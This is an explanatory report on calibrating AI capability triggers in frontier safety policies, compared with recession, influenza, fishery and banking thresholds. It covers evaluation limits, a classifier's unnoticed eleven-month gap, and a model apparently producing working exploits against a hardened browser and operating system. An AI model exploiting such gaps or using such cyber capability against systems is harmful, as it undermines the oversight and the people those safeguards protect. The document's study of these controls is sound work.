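# Calibrating AI capability triggers that have fired rarely or never

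## What a capability trigger is and what calibrating one requires

A capability trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that requires a stated response when an AI model reaches a stated level of capability. The threshold is the level of the measured quantity at which the trigger fires. It fires when someone judges that the condition has been met, whether or not harm would have followed. The companies that build the most capable models began to publish capability triggers in late 2023. These mainly cover cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and help with biological or chemical weapons. By December 2025, twelve companies had published similar safety policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

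Where a threshold ought to lie is hard to say, because hardly anyone has experience of crossing one.

### An if-then commitment, worked through

The promise behind a trigger is also called an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which the "if" is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In its notes, the person has a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a substantial chance means, for instance, more than 10 percent.

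Under the "then" part, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has them can remove the restrictions. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

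A developer needs a test to tell whether the "if" condition has been met. The ideal test would give novices the model and some basic equipment, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model, but nobody can safely run that experiment. Testers can instead set people laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about biology, which is quick. Answering the questions is strictly easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is probably no substitute for an expert adviser, but doing well is only weak evidence that it could be one. A developer may therefore choose to act when tests suggest that the model is near the dangerous level, without waiting for proof that it has reached it.

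Three frameworks come up repeatedly below. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, originally tied capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, such as ASL-3. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, each defined as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route.

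People disagree about how firmly these rules bind developers. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped its promise to stop developing a dangerous model in cases where a competitor had already released a comparable one, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi read the new version as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. This matters for calibration because if a trigger doesn't oblige the developer to do anything in particular, the consequences of its firing aren't fixed, and without fixed consequences no one can say how often it should fire.

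The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compares ways to set safety thresholds in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no such history. They could use the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Most have settled on measuring capability as a compromise, although their concern is harm and the Forum calls capability an "indirect proxy for risk".

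### Misses, false alarms and the position of the threshold

Calibration means setting or moving a threshold so that its misses and false alarms match what its designers will accept. Each model falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the trigger fired and whether the model was dangerous. A model counts as dangerous if serious harm would have been likely without the safeguards the trigger calls for.

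| | Model is dangerous | Model is not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger fires** | Correct firing: safeguards go on, and they were needed | False alarm: safeguards go on for nothing |
| **Trigger does not fire** | Miss: the model goes out without safeguards that it needed | Correct silence: no safeguards, and none needed |

Suppose a test gives each model a score from 0 to 100, and ten models have taken it. Four are dangerous, with scores of 55, 70, 80 and 90. Six are harmless, with scores of 20, 35, 40, 60, 65 and 75. A threshold of 50 catches all four dangerous models but also fires on three harmless ones. Raising it to 68 leaves only one false alarm, but the trigger then misses the model at 55. A threshold of 78 produces no false alarms but misses two dangerous models. No threshold classifies all ten correctly, because the two groups' scores overlap. The designer has to decide how many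 false alarms to accept to avoid one miss.

A test that better distinguished models with the capability from those without it would reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas moving the threshold cannot reduce both at once. Existing tests make both errors. Testers may miss a capability because they prompted the model badly or gave it too few tools. They may also get a false alarm because the model memorised similar problems during training.

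False alarms do harm by holding back useful work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) points out that capabilities that speed up drug discovery are close to those that would help someone make a weapon. Safeguards that block the second will therefore tend to obstruct the first. The Forum favors the if-then structure because it avoids both spending on safeguards too early and adding protection too late.

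### What ordinary recalibration needs, and why AI lacks it

A forecaster warns farmers of frost whenever the predicted overnight temperature falls below a threshold, and a thermometer shows in the morning whether there was a frost. After a few winters, the forecaster can count the misses and false alarms and adjust the threshold. This requires many warnings, and the forecaster must learn the outcome after each one, which is possible because covering the crops doesn't change the temperature. It also requires winters to be similar enough that past ones are a guide to the next.

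AI capability triggers fail on all three counts, starting with the number of firings. The rules date only from late 2023, so the record is short. It will stay thin because the capability of a developer's best model mostly goes up, whereas temperatures rise and fall. Once one model has crossed a threshold, its successors will usually be above it too, and their firings don't independently test where the threshold should be. One developer with one threshold may therefore get only one informative crossing. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nuclear engineers can estimate risk from historical rates of component failure, whereas numerical estimates for frontier AI, where they exist, often come from consulting experts.

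Outcomes are also missing, and a longer record would not supply them, because the response to a firing is meant to prevent the harm. If a developer adds safeguards against weapons advice and no attack follows, the safeguards may have stopped one, the model may never have been able to help, or nobody may have tried. The developer can count the requests its filters blocked, but it cannot see what the senders would have done with an answer. The problem of the hidden outcome is that safeguards make it impossible to observe whether harm would have occurred without them, so the two cells in the upper row of the table above look identical from outside.

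In announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It applied the safeguards as a precaution. That may well have been the right decision, but it provides no evidence about whether the threshold was in the right place.

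The lower row of the table, where the trigger stays silent, is easier to observe, though only in part. A harmful event after the trigger stayed silent would reveal a miss. The absence of harm is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a dangerous model does no damage until someone misuses it or it acts harmfully on its own. A disaster could therefore show that a threshold was too high, but no ordinary run of events could show that it was too low. Meanwhile, the delays and refused requests caused by firing are visible every day. A developer who adjusted the threshold based on what was visible would see only reasons to raise it until the first disaster.

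Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to settle the biology question, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. In late 2026, Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, according to an outside analysis described in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

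Developers also change the rules. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy's version history that it split its threshold for automated AI research into two in March 2025 and revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds first set out in it. These revisions may all have good reasons, but firings before and after a change in wording are not observations of the same thing.

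Even with a fixed model and a fixed rule, the baseline for comparison can shift. OpenAI's High level for biology is based on the help a model gives beyond the tools available in 2021. Meta considers whether a model enables something "net new", beyond what existing tools and other frontier models already allow. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep", where several models each add too little risk to count but the total becomes large.

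### Reaching the level, danger at the level, and readiness

Asking whether a trigger "worked" combines three separate questions: did the model reach the stated level, is a model at that level dangerous, and was the response ready in time?

The dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is about whether it has been met. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation of the company, concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already met it. METR had spent eleven weeks with the company's internal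 data and estimated that progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. That range is consistent with the threshold having been met or not. Outsiders are even less able to tell, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

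Whether a model has reached a capability level is a separate question from whether it is dangerous at that level. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgments are consistent because an early-warning threshold should fire before the danger arrives.

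A response can also begin before anyone has settled either point. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August 2026, and paused work that fell short of the new standard, because it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for cyberattacks. The pressing question is then whether safeguards are ready. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that was far enough below a threshold, or one that had passed it and already had the required safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company has since held back a later model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because it lacked the time to meet its safety standards. Even a threshold set exactly at the dangerous level can be useless if the safeguards take a year to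 build and the next model takes three months.

The missing record would mostly have answered the question about danger, so substitutes are most needed there. Controlled experiments and expert estimates address that question directly by trying to link a test score to a chance of harm. Statistical methods for rare events can put an upper bound on that chance when there have been few or no harmful events. Near misses, in which some barriers failed but serious harm did not follow, provide evidence about danger and about whether the remaining safeguards were adequate. The AI firings so far mostly show how developers decide that a model has reached a level and how prepared they were. They provide little evidence about danger because the outcome is hidden. Precursor capabilities, the simpler abilities that a model needs before it can have the dangerous one, help show how near the level is and how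 much time remains. Triggers in other fields can show how delay affects a rule, though only by analogy. Simulation can test measurement, threshold and response together, but the link between capability and harm has to be assumed.

### Whether calibration is the right aim

One might object that calibration requires observing errors, and here even one error may be too many. OpenAI tracks only those risks whose harm would be, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable", and the Frontier Model Forum lists irreversibility among the features that justify these frameworks. If the first miss could result in a pandemic, developers should not plan to improve the threshold by observing several misses. On this view, a developer should set the threshold by precaution alone, well below anything that might be dangerous, and accept the false alarms.

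I̶t̶ is a strong objection to waiting for a record.

That argument is much weaker against choosing a number carefully, because precaution needs a number too. "Well below" has to mean a particular score on a particular test. The Carnegie Endowment piece concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out fully that a given model has the dangerous capability. A developer who demanded certainty would therefore have to treat every model as dangerous, and the trigger would no longer distinguish one model from another. Anyone who settles for less than certainty accepts some chance of missing a dangerous model. The 10 percent in the Carnegie example is one such choice, and so is the unstated degree of doubt at which OpenAI decided that it could not rule out the Critical level.

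How far a developer can rely on precaution also depends on how burdensome a false alarm would be. Anthropic reported that it could put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, which made it easy to err on the side of firing. It expects that the safeguards it once envisaged for higher levels might be impossible without collective action, and it found that its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. A precautionary threshold is therefore easiest to defend where the response imposes little burden. Where the response is to halt development, the developer will have to justify the threshold without relying on a record of past firings.

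## Triggers with a long record in fisheries, recessions and influenza

Some fields use if-then rules whose conditions have been met many times. A rise in unemployment can trigger payments to households, a rise in doctor visits can start a vaccination drive, and a fall in the number of fish can close a fishery. Officials can check these thresholds against decades of measurements. But a threshold is often based on few independent events, and where there are fewest, people have used events from other places.

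### Recessions

In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019), Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the US Federal Reserve, proposed that the government automatically send money to individuals at the start of a recession. Payments would begin when the three-month average of the unemployment rate was at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous twelve months. Economists now call this condition the Sahm rule and mostly use it to judge whether a recession has begun.

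In April 2008, for example, the three-month average was 5.0 percent, 0.5 points above its low of 4.5 percent a year earlier. The rule would therefore have fired four months into the recession.

Averaging over three months smooths out random monthly movements that might otherwise set off payments. Measuring the rise in unemployment, instead of comparing it with a fixed level, allows for slow changes in the unemployment rate of a healthy economy. The Congressional Budget Office's estimates of that rate run from 6.2 percent in 1978 to 4.6 percent in 2019, so a trigger fixed at 6 percent could have fired in 1978 even if the economy was healthy.

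Sahm checked the rule against six recessions. It would have fired in March 1974, April 1980, November 1981, November 1990, June 2001 and April 2008, on average within three months of the recession's start. From 1970 to 2018 it would have fired only during a recession or soon after one. Earlier in the postwar period she found one false alarm, in 1959, and a recession followed it six months later. She used the unemployment figures that officials had at the time, because the revised figures would generally have made the rule fire a few months sooner and so seem more timely than it would have been in practice.

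None of those firings set off any payments, because nobody had written the rule yet. The Sahm rule therefore largely avoids the problem of the hidden outcome, though governments did respond to these recessions in other ways. Sahm notes that measured slumps already include the effect of past stimulus, and that an estimate of the slump without that stimulus might be a better guide to how large the payments should be.

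Six recessions are not many for a rule with three adjustable numbers: the length of the average, the length of the look-back and the size of the rise. Sahm already knew the dates of the recessions when she proposed these numbers, so a perfect fit is weaker evidence than six successful predictions would be. She also proposed a second threshold, a rise of 2 points after the first firing, to trigger a further year of payments in severe recessions. Only three recessions would have met it.

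The rule fired again on 2 August 2024, when the government published the July jobs figures. *The Sahm Rule Explained*, by the data vendor DatasetIQ, gives the three-month average as 4.13 percent against a low of 3.60, a rise of 0.53 points. Sahm doubted the signal that day, as Daniel (2024) reported in *This recession indicator is flashing red*. Marketplace's *How reliable is the Sahm rule as a recession indicator* (2024) quotes her as saying that the rule indicated a recession "but Sahm says we're not". The same article explains that unemployment also rises when people who had not been looking for work start to look.

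Economic output was still growing, at 1.4 percent in the first quarter of 2024 and 2.8 percent in the second. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Sahm Rule Trigger*, cautioned that no theory requires a recession at 0.5 points. The rule rests on a pattern in a small sample, and that pattern may not last. By April 2026, according to DatasetIQ, the committee that dates US recessions had not declared one for 2024 or 2025.

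The firing therefore looks like a false alarm. If we include the rule's firing in the 2020 pandemic, it went from no false alarms in seven firings since the 1970s to one in eight. The Federal Reserve started cutting interest rates that September, so someone could still argue that the danger was real and the cuts averted it.

The rule nearly fired again. By November 2025 the rise had reached 0.43 points, according to Moody's Analytics figures in Magyar Hírlap's *Nő a munkanélküliség, nő a recesszió esélye* (2025). Mark Zandi, the firm's chief economist, worried that the rule could miss a very weak labor market, because stricter immigration policy was holding down the supply of workers and could keep unemployment low. A change in the supply of workers can therefore make either a false alarm or a miss more likely at the same 0.5-point threshold. The reading was back at zero by 3 December 2026,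 EconoTimes reported in *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 3* (2026).

The right threshold also depends on the trigger's purpose. Employ America, a policy group, points out in *Even if Sahm rules might not be right this time* that people generally design such rules to give no false alarms, so some risk of recession remains even when the rule has not fired. That is acceptable for starting relief payments in a recession that has already begun. A trigger meant to prevent the event would need a lower threshold, and its designers would have to accept more false alarms.

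### Influenza

Influenza epidemics occur most winters in temperate countries, so epidemiologists get roughly one new event a year. The Moving Epidemic Method uses data from past seasons to set a threshold for the next one. *Influenza surveillance in Europe* (Vega, Lozano and colleagues, 2012) tested it on 20 sets of weekly data from 19 countries or regions. Fifteen sets were counts of influenza-like illness, mostly from visits to general practitioners. The other five were counts of acute respiratory infections, a wider category that includes infections with many other viruses.

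The method first locates the epidemic in each past season. It finds the busiest week, then the busiest run of two weeks, then of three, and records each run's share of the season's cases. It stops when another week would add less than a set share of the season's cases, between 2 and 4 percent depending on the country. If the busiest ten-week run holds 80 percent of the cases and the busiest eleven-week run holds 82, a country with a setting of 2.5 percent has a ten-week epidemic. The weeks before that run are pre-epidemic.

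The threshold comes from those quieter weeks. The method takes the highest pre-epidemic rates from each season, about 30 in all, so six per season from five seasons or three per season from ten. It then calculates

threshold = *m* + 1.645 × *s*

where *m* is the mean of those rates and *s* is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they scatter. The factor 1.645 puts the threshold at a level that about 95 percent of such weeks would stay below if the rates followed a normal distribution. With a mean of 50 cases per 100,000 people and a standard deviation of 12, the threshold would be about 70.

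Vega and colleagues required at least five seasons of data. They didn't settle on a best number, since using more than ten seasons may improve accuracy but also brings in slow changes in reporting and in the population. To measure errors, they removed one season at a time, calculated a threshold from the rest, and applied it to the removed season. Sensitivity in the table is the share of epidemic weeks above the threshold, and specificity is the share of other weeks below it. The last column gives the median time between the alert and the start of the epidemic, whether the alert came early or late.

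| Data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Distance from epidemic start |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 sets | 71.8% | 95.5% | 1 week |
| Influenza-like illness | 75.7% | 96.0% | 1 week |
| Acute respiratory infection | 60.1% | 94.1% | 2 weeks |
| Belgium (influenza-like illness) | 94.6% | 98.7% | 0 weeks |
| Norway (influenza-like illness) | 59.6% | 91.4% | 4.5 weeks |
| Albania (acute respiratory infection) | 50.0% | 94.8% | 4 weeks |

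The imbalance between the two error rates suits the authors. They consider specificity more important because announcing an epidemic attracts media attention and leads to the use of antiviral drugs and other measures.

No independent record showed when each epidemic began, so Vega and colleagues treated the method's own results for the removed season as the truth. The percentages therefore measure only how well a threshold calculated from some seasons agrees with the same method's results for another, not how well it agrees with laboratory tests for the virus.

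During the 2009–10 influenza pandemic, the method counted 13 weeks of alerts in Norway and 11 in Israel as false, but those weeks belonged to the first of two waves in each country. The method allows for only one epidemic per season, so it classed the first wave as part of the quiet period.

Recalibration moves these thresholds a good deal. In a second paper, *Influenza surveillance in Europe*, Vega, Lozano and colleagues (2015) recalculated them each year for 28 countries, using five to ten past seasons and leaving out the pandemic one. England's threshold fell from 42.1 cases per 100,000 in 2001–02 to 15.3 in 2013–14. If officials had kept the 2001–02 threshold, they would have needed nearly three times as many cases to declare an epidemic in 2013–14 as they did with the updated one.

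Covid then disrupted Spain's network of volunteer doctors, which had reported influenza since 1996, and the replacement system counted cases differently. In *Establishing Epidemic and Intensity Thresholds After a Major Change*, Puerto, Lozano and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the history from diagnostic codes in health records from 13 of Spain's 19 regions, going back to 2010. The rebuilt series closely matched the new system in the years they overlapped. The researchers dropped three Covid-era seasons and kept ten.

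This worked well for influenza-like illness, where a threshold of 36 cases per 100,000 had a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. Specificity was only 57 percent for acute respiratory infections, as one would expect when the seasons of many viruses overlap to form one long season.

Other researchers faced the same choice about the Covid years and didn't all choose the same way. Ontas (2026), in *Establishing influenza epidemic thresholds and intensity levels in Türkiye*, excluded two seasons and cut a third short. In 2020–21 an average of 0.08 percent of Turkish samples tested positive for influenza, which he attributed more to disrupted testing than to a real absence of the virus. With the ten seasons he used, sensitivity was 77 percent and specificity 88 percent. Russian officials updated their baseline with seven seasons that included the Covid years, according to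 *Resurgence of Influenza Circulation in the Russian Federation*. Deciding which past years resemble the future takes judgment as well as data.

England's health security agency faced a problem closer to the one with AI when it needed thresholds for Covid, a new disease that had no settled season and lacked five years of consistent data. In *Setting thresholds to determine COVID-19 activity levels*, Sinnathamby, Bourouphael and colleagues (2024) used the mean and standard deviation of a single season. They set the bands for high and very high activity at 3 and 5 standard deviations, after cut-offs at 4 and 6 worked badly.

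The researchers checked the approach by applying it to influenza admissions, again using one season. The results closely matched the thresholds that the Moving Epidemic Method produced from five seasons. This is encouraging, but influenza has a regular season, unlike Covid. The researchers warn that their method may be unstable until more data accumulate. The season they used also had many hospital admissions, which made the following year's baseline high.

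### Borrowing from other fish stocks and other countries

Fisheries managers use a harvest control rule to set the permitted catch according to the size of a fish stock. The permitted catch changes at reference points, which are levels of stock size or fishing pressure. *Operational Harvest Control Rules and their Application* (Zahner, 2023) describes the rule for Pacific herring in Prince William Sound, Alaska. Fishing is banned when the stock is below 19,958 tonnes. Above that, the share of the stock that may be caught rises in a straight line to 20 percent at 38,875 tonnes, then stays there. If the line starts from zero, a stock of 29,400 tonnes, about halfway along, would allow a catch of 10 percent, or roughly 2,900 tonnes.

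The herring had collapsed from more than 80,000 tonnes to under 20,000 by 1994. The fishery has stayed closed except for a brief reopening in 1997 and 1998, which has cost Alaskan communities more than $250 million. Scientists have assessed the stock nearly every year and found that it did not recover after the rule fired, so fishing alone was probably not keeping it low. This doesn't show whether 19,958 tonnes was the right limit, because nobody knows how the stock would have fared with some fishing. The stock has since risen above the limit several times, but the state has chosen not to reopen the fishery. Zahner also used simulations to compare ten possible rules for the herring fishery.

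Many stocks have no long record of their own, but biologists can borrow a reference point for them by putting different species on a common scale. One such scale is spawning per recruit, the amount of spawning expected from a young fish over its life. Fishing lowers this amount by killing fish before they finish breeding, and biologists express what is left as a percentage of the level without fishing. For a well-studied stock, they can estimate the percentage at which each generation only just replaces itself.

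Suppose ten well-studied stocks need 8, 10, 12, 14, 17, 19, 22, 25, 29 and 38 percent. A limit of 20 percent would protect six of them, and a limit of 30 percent would protect nine. A manager with an unstudied stock can set the limit at 30 percent and accept roughly a one-in-ten chance that it is too low, provided the new stock resembles the others. Mace and Sissenwine's *How Much Spawning per Recruit Is Enough?* (1993) is the classic application of this idea.

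Bank regulators similarly pool data from many countries, because a single country may go decades without a banking crisis. Their indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's ratio of private borrowing to national output and its long-run trend. Researchers line up the years before each crisis, and for each possible threshold they count the crises it would have caught and the quiet periods in which it would have fired.

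Under a 2010 guide from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, an extra capital requirement begins when a country's ratio of credit to GDP is 2 percentage points above its long-term trend. The requirement rises steadily with the gap and reaches its maximum, 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, at 10 points. A country with a ratio of 150 percent and a trend of 144 percent has a gap of 6 points, halfway between the two thresholds, so its requirement under the guide is 1.25 percent. National regulators may depart from the guide. When they follow it, the outcome is harder to interpret, because the extra capital is meant to help banks survive the downturn.

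### What pooling requires

Pooling lengthens a record by treating events in different fish stocks, countries or recessions as evidence about the same relation. These need not be identical, but their differences limit how much data from one reveals about another.

A standard formula makes this exact. Suppose a unit has *n* observations of its own, each with variance σ², and the true values for different units scatter around a common average with variance τ². The best estimate for the unit, when both kinds of variation are normally distributed, gives its own mean the weight

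*w* = *n*τ² / (*n*τ² + σ²)

and gives the common average the rest. If σ is 20 and τ is 10, one observation has a weight of 0.2 and sixteen have a weight of 0.8. With no observations, the estimate is simply the common average, and its typical error is τ. Pooling therefore helps most when a unit has little data and the units differ little, and estimating τ requires several units whose true values are at least roughly known.

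Influenza thresholds show how large τ can be. In 2013–14 the threshold was 8.6 cases per 100,000 in Sweden and 265.1 in Slovakia, according to Vega and colleagues. An average of the two would be useless in both countries. But the procedure, which each country ran on its own data, transferred well.

Ontas provides a more direct test of borrowed thresholds. He calculated Türkiye's threshold as 10.59 percent of samples testing positive, then used the same measure on pooled data from each of two groups of countries. Western Asia's threshold of 11.50 percent would have worked well for Türkiye, but South West Europe's 20.43 percent would have delayed its alerts. Yet Türkiye's average season was slightly more closely correlated with South West Europe's (0.939) than with Western Asia's (0.922). Correlation measures whether two curves rise and fall together, but a borrowed threshold also requires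 them to reach similar levels.

Forecasts can be wrong even when they are based on closely related cases. The herring in Prince William Sound have not recovered, which is unusual among herring populations worldwide, so a forecast based on other herring would have been too optimistic.

### Are AI models, developers or risk domains alike enough?

Successive models from one developer are so alike that each adds little information. They often share training data and methods, and a flaw in one test can bias the results for all of them in the same way. If each pair of *n* observations has a correlation of ρ, the observations carry as much information about their average as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, ten models carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

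The Moving Epidemic Method sets its threshold from weeks with little influenza. A developer could also use past models this way, by setting a threshold just above the scores of models that people have used widely without serious harm. But that threshold would fire for nearly every new leading model, dangerous or not, because the capability of the best models keeps rising, whereas influenza falls back to a low level after each winter.

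Evidence about how much help is dangerous should carry over more readily between developers, because a person trying to make a weapon faces the same laboratory work whichever company's model they use. However, OpenAI and Meta measure that help from different baselines. Shared tests and a shared baseline would remove much of that difference, as a common measure did for the countries Ontas studied.

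More firings of AI capability triggers would not supply the outcomes needed to calibrate them. If each of the nine companies that METR found to have capability thresholds crossed one, there would be more firings than Sahm had recessions. But Sahm knew which rises in unemployment had come with a recession, and fisheries biologists know which stocks collapsed. If safeguards followed all nine firings, nobody would see what would have happened without them, so nobody could use the firings to estimate how much the dangerous level varies between models.

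Risk domains are the hardest to pool. Mixing several viruses cut the specificity of Spain's threshold from 98 to 57 percent, even though those viruses cause similar symptoms and the same doctors report them. Cyberattacks and biological weapons have less in common. Many people attempt cyberattacks, and victims often notice them within days or months, so a record of harm could build up fairly quickly. Biological attacks are rare and require physical materials and laboratory skill. Automating AI research may do no direct harm, and its danger lies in what it makes possible later. Knowing which test score signals danger in cybersecurity would not help developers set the threshold in biology. They could more plausibly apply lessons about testing across domains, such as how often a first evaluation understates what a model can do, because better tests can later reveal that error without anyone being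 harmed.

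## AI capability triggers that have fired since 2025

The AI capability triggers that have fired so far show what developers treat as crossing a threshold and what they do next, but they cannot show which safeguards were needed. The table lists the main cases since 2025. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's current thresholds for help with known and novel chemical or biological weapons, respectively. An alert threshold is set below the dangerous level and is meant to fire before a model reaches it.

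| Date | Developer and model | Threshold | Evidence cited | Confirmed or not ruled out | Response | Learned later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, weapons of mass destruction | Strong results on biology tests | Not ruled out | Filters on weapons questions, tighter security for the weights | A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results |
| Mid-2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Alert threshold for cyberattacks | Cyber tests | Alert level reached, dangerous level not | More frequent testing, faster work on safeguards | – |
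| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High, biology | Biology tests, without definitive proof of help to novices | Not ruled out | Safeguards before release | OpenAI followed the same approach with Astra |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cyber | Cyber tests | Not ruled out | Cyber safeguards at release | OpenAI strengthened them at each later launch |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1 and CB-2 | Biology and chemistry tests | CB-2 judged not crossed | CB-1 safeguards stayed on | A classifier had had an eleven-month gap |
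| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical, cyber | First internal tests, expert opinion | Not ruled out | Pause for Astra work below a new security standard | OpenAI confirmed the level 25 days later |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical, cyber | Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Confirmed | Advanced cyber work limited to a few testers | OpenAI held back the next version |
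| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, no single model | Automated AI research | Rate of progress, forecasts for future models | Expected | Further reports promised | – |

A developer has declared only once, on 1 September 2026, that a particular model had reached the dangerous level its trigger describes. In four other cases, the developer acted because it could not show that its model was below the trigger level.

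### Firing without proof

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without establishing that the model had passed the threshold. OpenAI reasoned similarly about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer, and later about the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Before the trigger fired for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI was already planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'" in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through flaws unknown to the systems' makers, or can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants.

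Firing a trigger as a precaution lowers its threshold in practice, though not in wording, by an amount that depends on the test's accuracy. Suppose the stated threshold is 70 points, the test's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and nothing else is known about the model. A developer that acts whenever there is more than a 5 percent chance that the model has reached 70 will act at scores above about 54 (70 − 1.645 × 10). A developer that tolerates a 20 percent chance will wait until about 62. If a better test halves the error, the first developer will also wait until about 62.

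Neither company has attached a percentage to "cannot rule out", so outsiders cannot work out how likely a capability must be before these triggers fire. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a firing was a false alarm, because that depends on whether the model was dangerous, and even its capability is in doubt.

Anthropic reached the opposite judgment on CB-2, though the case was close. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic had revised that threshold the month before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the revision along with a new version of the threshold for automated AI research. Anyone tracking whether models are getting closer to CB-2 therefore has to account for changes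 in the threshold as well as in the models.

Safeguards applied after a trigger fires can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a personal blog post, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The company then raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, but still rated it "low".

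Even a complete absence of misuse during those eleven months, when the trigger had fired but part of the response was missing, would be weak evidence of what the model could have helped someone do. An attacker would have had to find a gap that Anthropic itself had missed.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's cyber threshold went from High to Critical in about seven months. On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests on a model still in development, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

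- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for a complete cyberattack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

The announcement was based on expert assessments and "significant advancements" in the tests, and it contained no scores. Help Net Security noted at the time that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. Even so, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored every application in which Astra could act on its own. It also said it would have government agencies and AI safety organizations test the model.

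OpenAI made the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes three kinds of additional evidence the company had gathered by then.

One was a public benchmark, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent, but the flaws in a public benchmark may have been in a model's training data, so a perfect score is ambiguous. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than the earlier model GPT‑5.6 Sol, while generating much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

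The strongest evidence came from tests in which experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran Astra's commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to let an ordinary user gain full control.

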